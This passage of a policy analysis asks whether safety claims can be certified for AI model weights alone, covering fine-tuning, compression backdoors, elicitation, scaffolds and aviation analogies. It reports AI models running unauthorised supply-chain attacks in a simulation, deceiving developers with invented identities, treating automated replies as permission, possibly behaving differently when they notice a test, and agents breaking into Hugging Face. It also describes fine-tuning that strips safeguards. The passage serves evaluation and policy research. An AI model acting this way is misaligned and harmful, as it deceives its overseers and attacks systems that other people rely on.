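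Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested a model larger than about seven billion weights, so test results may change less for leading models. Egashira and colleagues showed that a hostile developer could exploit compression by preparing weights that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed. If a rival state supplies the weights, the certifier would need to test the compressed copy as well as the original.

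The evidence on merging is thinner. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two safety-trained models with the untrained version it came from. As the share of the older weights grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the level of the untrained model. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The study argues that such a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the untrained model. That may be true for the public, but it doesn't help a buyer who relied on the trained model's certificate. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a well-chosen merge can also reverse the loss of safety from fine-tuning, though merged models still need their own safety tests.

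### Can a certificate allow small changes?

Few operators could use a certificate that ended with any change to the weights, so a certifier might cover all modifications below a stated size. The amount of training is an obvious measure of size. The EU already uses a training compute threshold, set at a third of the compute used to train the original model, to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

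Experiments by Guo and colleagues show how poorly a safety test result can hold up after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
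| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

With full fine-tuning, 100 examples did most of the harm, and increasing the number to 5,000 usually did no more. A hundred examples are a tiny fraction of the original training data, far below any limit a regulator is likely to set. The 5,000-example results need more caution because training that heavy damaged the whole model. Llama's score on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely better than guessing, and few operators would use a model that weak.

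Adapters did less harm at first and more as the data grew, but limiting the amount of data is not enough, because its content matters more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, ranked harmless examples by how far each would push the weights towards those of a deliberately harmful copy and away from those of a safer one. They then trained adapters on five sets of 1,000 examples from the same ordinary collection, from the riskiest set to the least risky. For Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 80% with the riskiest set to 5% with the least risky. For Qwen 3 8B, it ranged from 71% to under 3%.

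Adapters don't reliably do less damage than full fine-tuning, either. When Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B with a tenth of the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, the model gave unsafe answers only 11% of the time, even after training on the riskiest set. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned at a rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the damage they found.

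Size has some predictive value when everything else stays the same. With 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples, more data consistently made Qwen 3 8B less safe. But the decline was uneven. In a run on Dolly, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights completed most of their shift in the harmful direction, then dropped below 1 as they shifted a little further. A limit would have to be set below the point where the score dropped sharply, and the pattern differed between models and datasets.

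A certifier could instead limit Δ, the distance the weights have moved. But with Kaya's shuffled and reversed errors, changes of equal size had different or opposite effects. The direction of a change predicts its effect better, and Wang and colleagues' scores ranked the five sets correctly in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, computing the scores requires the operator's training data, which a foreign ministry would be reluctant to share. A certifier could therefore use a size limit to trigger retesting, but a modified copy within the limit would still need a test. For quantisation, the certifier could test copies in a few standard formats in advance and list the fingerprint of each, since those formats account for much of its use. That wouldn't work for fine-tuning, because every operator's data is different.

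### Weights that anyone can change

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama, so the certifier can't know who has modified the model or how. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded.

A safety claim about an open-weight model holds only as long as the model's protections resist tampering. One approach is to train the model so that its protections survive later fine-tuning. Researchers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Developers seldom test whether protections survive hostile fine-tuning. At the time of their review, Casper and colleagues knew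 of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Filtering the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained from the start without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They did as well as other models on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Such models have to be taught the subject, whereas ten examples can undo a refusal that only hides what a model already knows or can do.

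Filtering has limits too. It seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, and OpenAI's version of it had little effect in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the attacker also has to find suitable training data. An operator may also be able to supply the missing information without retraining the model. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text containing the answer.

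## Which safety claims can be made about weights alone?

The claims in a certificate that names only a file of weights have to stay true whatever prompts, documents, tools and scaffolds an operator adds. If operators hold their own copies of the weights, the claims also have to stay true after fine-tuning. A claim that the model will refuse harmful requests clearly doesn't meet this standard. Some critics argue that hardly any safety claim about a model could.

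### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* mainly argues that models lack the context needed to tell whether a request is harmful. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. It is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model can therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises the same problem, because someone can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

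The essay allows a few exceptions for output that is a problem however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material or memorised copyrighted text. Narayanan and Kapoor had also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented.

The risk from an output depends on how likely the system is to produce it and how much harm it does. The argument about context concerns only the harm. In the exceptions, the harm is much the same everywhere, but the likelihood still varies with the system prompt, the safeguards and any fine-tuning. So even in these cases, a certifier can't make a claim that holds for the weights alone.

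A safety claim about weights alone could still hold if the likelihood of harm were close to zero in every system. The phishing argument assumes a model that can write a good email, but a model that can't is no use to a phisher in any context. The essay's example of biological weapons has the same gap. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing to assist with any bioengineering. But a model with no knowledge of bioengineering couldn't help even if it never refused. They seem to accept that models differ in capability, since they want testers to give early warning when the newest ones can, for instance, automate a whole chain of steps in a cyberattack.

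Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This claim is hard to dispute but weaker than the title suggests. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may be well worth doing even though fine-tuning on a hundred examples can undo it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models isn't useless, so the two sides are fairly close on where to put safety measures. A certificate needs a property that stays the same when the system changes, and neither side's argument establishes one.

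The most general objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the way components, people and organisations interact. Dobbe (2025) draws on it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* to argue that the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts, confuses safety with reliability. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still do grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute people. Weather models are sometimes wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because pilots can respond to sudden changes. So a component's reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and Dobbe concludes that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation".

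If "safety" means freedom from all serious harm, he is right, and a certificate on weights shouldn't use the word without saying which harm it means. But system safety also includes eliminating hazards, which engineers can sometimes do inside a component. A hydraulic fluid that can't burn won't feed a fire in any machine, even if the machine is dangerous in other ways. A certificate could make a similarly narrow claim about a model.

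A language model has no single error rate until someone specifies what it will be asked and what else will be in its input. An and colleagues changed the rate of unsafe answers several-fold just by adding paragraphs from Wikipedia. Dobbe may therefore concede too much when he treats reliability as a property that one can analyse in the model alone.

### A limit for every configuration

Let *R*(*w*, *c*) be the probability that a system with weights *w* causes a particular harm over a particular period, where *c* is everything in the configuration apart from the weights. A certificate on the weights with limit *r* claims that

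*R*(*w*, *c*) ≤ *r* for every *c* in *C*,

where *C* is the set of covered configurations. A test measures *R* for a few members of *C*. To say anything about the others, the certifier needs a reason to think that they are no worse.

Suppose a certifier runs one configuration 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The certifier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number *n* of runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

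This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the certifier notices every failure. The runs in AISI's hacking exercise, for example, weren't independent. If a model recognises tests, its test runs may not resemble real use. If the certifier notices only half the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the configuration that the certifier tested. An office agent with ten on/off settings has 1,024 configurations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take over three million runs. The certifier could instead draw a new configuration at random for every run. No failures in 3,000 such runs would put the average failure rate below 0.1%, but some configurations could still fail every time. If one configuration in 2,000 always failed, the certifier would have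 a 22% chance of never drawing it.

Long tasks raise another problem. If an agent fails on 0.1% of its steps, each step is independent and one failure is enough to cause the harm, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a model fails on 0.1% of steps, the share of 1,000-step tasks that fail depends on how those failures are distributed. Only 0.1% of tasks would fail if the failures were concentrated in tasks that went wrong at every step, but all of them would if each task contained exactly one failure. Measuring single steps can't show how failures are distributed, so a certifier has to test whole tasks as well. If steps fail independently, keeping the risk of failure in a 1,000-step task below 0.1% requires a failure rate of about one in a million per step, and the certifier would need about three million steps without a failure to show it.

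Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose statistical certificates of this kind. A public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs, and a testing tool then calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate without access to the weights. Their main example is an automatic braking system, where inputs vary within a range that engineers can describe. The method covers random variation but not deliberate attacks, and it relies on a statistical assumption that Levy and Perl concede doesn't hold for every kind of input. They also cite research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. Their certificate would therefore suit a system with a stated use better than weights that anyone may use for any purpose.

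### Inability arguments

A certifier doesn't have to test every configuration if one of them is at least as dangerous as all the others. Suppose a harm requires some ability, such as finding flaws in software, and configuration *c*\* brings out at least as much of that ability as any other in *C*. If the model can't cause the harm in *c*\*, it can't cause it in any other configuration in *C*.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how to make an inability argument, an argument that a model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Testers first list the ways in which people or the AI itself could cause one. They then design proxy tasks that are safe to run and that any model able to carry out one of those plans should also be able to do. They train the model to do these tasks and show that it still fails. Finally, they must argue that this training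 would have revealed the ability, that the model won't acquire it later, and that real attackers won't find much better methods than the testers did.

Clymer and colleagues also describe control arguments, which rely on safeguards, and trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the AI's good behaviour. Both assume that the weights are secure, since a thief could remove the safeguards or retrain the model. An inability argument is meant to hold even if the developer publishes the weights. If one state wants to certify copies held by another, only an inability argument doesn't depend on what the other state does with those copies.

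The argument is persuasive when the testers are much better equipped than the users. If specialists with ample computing power and the freedom to retrain a model can't get it to plan an attack on a power grid, a ministry's office assistant built on the same weights probably can't plan one either. The strength of a negative result as evidence therefore depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

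Testers can give the model tools, such as a browser or a command line, because a model may know how to do something but lack the means. They can also let it use more computation, by reasoning for longer or trying a task many times. They can also fine-tune the model themselves, first to remove its refusals and then to improve its skill at the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues prefer to fine-tune on human demonstrations of the task, because a model that still fails after being shown what to do probably lacks the ability. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because that method rewards a model's own successful attempts, and a model that never finds the right approach has none to learn from.

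Few developers report all of this work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A developer's claim that its model lacks a capability is weak evidence unless the developer also reports how hard it tried to elicit that capability.

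### OpenAI's worst-case test of open weights

The most thorough public example of an inability argument concerns gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough of either to build such a model from scratch.

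They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. To bring out its knowledge of biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model.

Testers have to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do. The released gpt-oss scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Someone who saw only that score could have thought the model didn't know the answers, but the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

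However, the retrained model beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by a single point. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on this evidence, an internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. This comparison relies on the earlier judgment of o3, so if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss too.

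The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. After training on 264 practice challenges, its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints. Training on another model's successful attempts, choosing the best of several possible next steps and similar methods each added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up too early.

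The researchers also estimated that the model would probably solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once if given about 367 attempts at each. They point out that an attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but might not risk it on a live system where someone could notice. The same weights are therefore more dangerous in a setting that allows unlimited attempts.

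This is good evidence of inability as of August 2025, and much better evidence than a refusal rate. But Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and they acknowledge that scaffolds that divide the work between several agents could have done better. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, especially in biology, which makes the negative result somewhat weaker by Clymer and colleagues' standard. Anyone can still download gpt-oss and run it in a scaffold that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it.

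### When a better scaffold arrives

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows how much a scaffold can change a model's measured ability. The model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions, using as few moves as possible. ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes the benchmark, uses the word "harness" for the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the game.

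In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the same GPT-5.6 Sol weights scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material when space ran out.

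The gap was even larger for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on a partly secret set of games under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's methods to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long records. The table gives the scores in percent. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

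| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

A tester who had used only the standard harness might have reported that Astra could solve well over half of these games but was far from mastering them, which would have been wrong on the day of publication. Raising the reasoning effort to its maximum wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. A spending cap wouldn't have prevented users from reaching this ability either, because every run with the adapter cost less than the cheapest run with the standard harness.

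ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and it published both of Astra's scores. Some news coverage mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

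An inability claim extends from testers to ordinary users only if the testers had the stronger configuration. Here the standard harness was weaker than what ordinary customers already had, since OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. A competent team looking for dangerous abilities would presumably have tried the developer's own settings, so the ARC gap probably overstates the error such a team would make. But even that team could not test scaffolds that nobody had written yet.

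Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with future scaffolds. Developers can show a margin of safety by demonstrating that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. Or they can monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, which works only while they control the weights. A certificate that covers copies outside the developer's control can therefore rely only on the margin, and there is no agreed way to decide how large it should be. The extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried in hacking gained at most four points, while the change of harness gained Astra between 36 and 80 points, depending on the reasoning effort.

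### Why tendencies carry over less well

An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability relies on testers knowing roughly which configuration would be most dangerous. They can usually work this out, because better tools, more time and suitable training tend to bring out more of what a model can do. They have no similar guide to which configuration will bring out a model's worst propensities. Gringras found that one scaffold made some models more sycophantic and others less so, although the average barely changed. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from models by asking them to format text as Python, a harmless request that a tester looking for the worst prompt would be unlikely to try first.

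Testers could search for the worst prompt automatically, but they would then be measuring whether someone can make the model misbehave. That is closer to a capability, and most current models can be made to misbehave. A propensity claim is about what the model does when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, which depends on what people ordinarily ask it and in what setting. Clymer and colleagues also point out that users together will try far more inputs than testers do, and that some inputs that cause serious misbehaviour may be too rare to come up in testing.

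Two tests of GPT-6 Astra produced very different results. AISI ran one before the model's public release in September 2026, in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the scope of its task, meaning that it slipped malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

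OpenAI found the opposite ranking in its own test, which was based on an incident in July when its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The report does not make clear whether Astra also ran without them. If it did, Astra behaved better than Sol in one configuration and worse in the other, and neither result is a fact about the weights alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, which may well be true of those settings.

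### What the test with the filters off established

Switching off the filters was the right choice for a claim about weights, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without filters. The result shows that these weights can carry out a complete supply chain attack in a simulation, and that they sometimes do so without being asked. One such run refutes a certificate that says they never would in any configuration. Loose instructions don't entirely explain the behaviour, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI told it that only the listed local systems were in scope.

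The 29.2% rate also depends on how AISI configured its simulation, so it is not a property of the weights alone. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The rate might be much lower in an office where a person answered "no", or higher in one where a script approved every request.

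The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. AISI says only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing elsewhere. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. The published percentages match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, finding no attacks would still be compatible with a true attack rate of up to 6%, about the same as Sol's.

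The test also could not show how dangerous the public version of Astra is. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this kind of activity, and measuring how often they succeed requires a different test with the safeguards on. In the notation above, a claim about safeguards states a limit on *R*(*w*, *c*) for configurations that include a particular filter or monitor, so it no longer applies once someone removes that safeguard. A certificate on the weights can't include such a claim, however good the filter is, because the filter isn't in the weights file. The file does contain trained refusals, but an operator with a copy can remove them.

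### What inability claims are left?

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong but expected them to stop working as AI improved. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. In some fields, inability arguments have already stopped working. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

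AI models' hacking skills have improved faster than AISI expected. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

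The test was easier than AISI had intended, because an error in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The network was small, with no real users, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. AISI hasn't shown that Astra can't defeat a well-staffed security team, though a certifier might still claim this because of those limits. AISI describes its results as the models' minimum capabilities and says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human help could improve the results. The same caution applies to Sol's failures, because two settings greatly raised that model's score on the puzzle games.

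Some claims of inability still hold when they are limited to harder tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the firm that supplied Anthropic's test environment, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges in four grades. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three grades and also no Elite ones. A certifier could therefore say that neither model solved an Elite challenge in Irregular's tests. Inferring a margin of safety from the grades would be rash. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so tasks that people find harder aren't always harder for a model, and the step from Hard to Elite may be smaller than it sounds.

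Safety claims about weights alone are easier to support for weaker models. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any system, though even for GPT-2 they find it hard to rule out every future scaffold. But a certificate is most useful for models that people want to run, and those are usually close to the best available. Open-weight models are also catching up. In 2025, AISI found that they trailed the leading models in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and its later tests found smaller gaps. AISI cautions that these tests don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by the newest commercial models. If they do, a claim that the best open-weight models can't do something will hold for only a few months longer than the same claim about the best closed models.

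Developers could also try to make a model unable to do certain things. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating capability control as a separate goal from alignment, calls for hard limits on what an AI can do that hold even when someone tries to get around them. It describes controls on the training data, the weights and the running system, and recommends combining them because each fails in its own way. A certificate on the weights could rely only on the controls over the data and the weights. Even with those controls, a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability that nobody taught it, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem. For a model trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, a certifier could claim that the weights don't contain certain knowledge, but whether the deployed system has that knowledge depends on the documents it can access.

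Claims that a model is dangerous are much easier to establish about the weights alone. AISI needed only one successful run to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's weights could break into Zero Energy, and no later scaffold can make that untrue. The finding applies to every unaltered copy run with similar tools and a similar budget. The median successful run cost $168.

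## How do other industries certify a part and the whole it goes into?

Few safety claims about weights hold in every system that someone could build from them. Makers of aircraft engines, smart card chips and headlamps have the same problem, because other firms build their parts into products the makers have never seen. The maker states the conditions under which the part is safe, and someone else checks that each product meets them. Regulators seldom ask the maker to show that the part is safe in every possible product.

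### Engines and aircraft

An aircraft engine design gets its own type certificate, separate from the aircraft's. *CS-E* (2025), the engine specifications of the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires the engine maker to list every part in the design, name the aircraft rules it assumes will apply, and identify equipment that the aircraft maker may attach but the certificate doesn't cover. The engine maker must also provide installation instructions that define the interfaces with the aircraft, and performance data for the weakest and strongest engine of the type. EASA's guidance adds that the engine maker should tell the aircraft maker which assumptions it made during certification. For an electronic control system, these include the quality of the power supply and how long it may be interrupted.

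The rules for thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, show how precise these conditions can be. The engine maker can include a reverser in the certified design, or it can get approval to use the engine with a reverser from outside the design, either by naming one or by fixing key characteristics such as the reverser's mass, centre of gravity and nozzle areas. If it does neither, the engine's data sheet prohibits reversers. Even when an engine passes its own tests with an equivalent duct in place of the reverser, the aircraft's certification typically requires a test of the engine with the actual reverser.

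Aircraft rules make the engine maker's conditions binding. FAA's *14 CFR part 25.901* (2022), a rule for large aeroplanes from the American aviation regulator, requires the installation to follow the engine's installation instructions. The European counterpart, quoted by FAA (2022), has the same requirement. If the engine depends on components outside its own design, the instructions must also state how reliable those components have to be, according to the American engine rules as published by ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator. Under FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*, the office that certifies the aircraft approves the installation.

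American aviation rules treat a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. A major change needs more scrutiny. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to repeat most of its investigation, the design needs a new type certificate.

Use can also trigger new checks. Some helicopter engines may deliver extra power for 30 seconds or two minutes if another engine fails. EASA requires the maker to prescribe the inspections and maintenance that must follow any such use before the next flight. The maker must also compare engines in service with those from the certification tests and revise its instructions if the two groups have aged differently.

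Besides a type certificate, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate from the state where it is registered before it can fly. Other states recognise the airworthiness certificate under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, quotes the condition in Article 33 that the issuing state's requirements must at least equal the agreed international minimum. Regulators usually accept each other's type certificates under separate agreements, which let the importing authority make its own checks.

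The treaty therefore attaches recognition to the whole aircraft and makes the state of registry responsible for it. For the office agent in the earlier example, the equivalent would be a certificate from state B, where the ministry runs the agent, even if the model's developer is in state A. ICAO describes the aviation system as based on mutual trust, but states can also inspect foreign airliners that land at their airports. They would have no similar opportunity to inspect an agent on a foreign ministry's internal network. The treaty also excludes military, customs and police aircraft, so it offers no precedent for certifying a government's most sensitive systems.

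### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The logic behind this division of work is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Computer scientists developed it to prove large programs correct one piece at a time. Let *A* be the conditions that a part *M* assumes and *G* the promise it makes. The statement

⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩

means that *M* keeps *G* in any surroundings that meet *A*. If the surroundings *E* do meet *A*, the system made of *M* and *E* keeps *G*.

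Suppose an engine maker promises a certain thrust as long as the power to the engine's controller never drops out for more than 50 milliseconds. The engine maker can show that this promise holds without seeing the aircraft, and the aircraft maker can show that its power supply meets the condition without opening the engine.

By the same logic, a new part can replace an old one without a new proof for the whole if it requires no more from the rest of the system and guarantees at least as much. An engine that gives the same thrust and tolerates power interruptions of 80 milliseconds meets this rule. One that gives more thrust but tolerates only 20 milliseconds doesn't, so the aircraft maker has to check the power supply again.

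In the notation used earlier, *A* determines the set *C* of covered configurations. If a certificate on weights states no conditions, *A* is empty and the guarantee has to hold in every configuration. Adding conditions makes the guarantee easier to meet, but someone then has to check that those conditions hold.

Feedback between parts complicates the proof. An engine may drive the generator that powers its own controller, so the engine's guarantee depends on the generator's, and vice versa. Engineers can avoid a circular argument by reasoning forward in time. They show that both parts start in a good state, and that if both guarantees have held so far, both will hold for the next moment. An agent has this kind of feedback too, because its earlier messages and tool results become part of its later input. But if the model's guarantee holds only most of the time, the argument weakens with every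 step.

Nothing in this reasoning guarantees that anyone has written *A* down correctly.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a part that had worked well on Ariane 4. This unit has its own computer and measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

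Some of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch and had no useful function in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept the software the same for both rockets.

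The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value within that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert about 30 seconds after lift-off. The unit's computer registered an error and shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit with identical hardware and software had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.

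The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

In assume-guarantee terms, the part's guarantee was to supply correct orientation data, and the assumption *A* included the condition that this value would fit into 16 bits. Ariane 4 met that condition, but Ariane 5 did not. The software had not changed, so a certificate that identified only the software would still have matched the unit on Ariane 5.

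The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the source code included no reason for the choice, and the inquiry found that the volume of other documents had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

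Two further decisions removed the chances to catch the mistake. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions but never against that trajectory. The partners had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Lions and his colleagues accepted the technical reasons for this but saw "a definite risk" in relying on a part's separate qualification or its earlier use. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

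The inquiry recommended explicitly stating all restrictions on the use of such equipment, looking for unstated assumptions in the code, and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. In response, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) promised a better exchange of information between equipment makers and system designers. The makers would report how their parts behave normally and when they fail, and the designers would report how they intended to use those parts. A developer that publishes a model's weights can provide the first kind of information but usually doesn't receive the second.

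The backup failed because engineers had designed it to protect against random hardware faults. A second unit helps when the first one breaks, but it has the same design errors. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure and raise the same concern about using one AI to check another, since models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. The risk is greater in Gringras's multi-agent scaffold, where the agent that checks the draft runs on the same weights as the agent that wrote it.

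### Security products and their attackers

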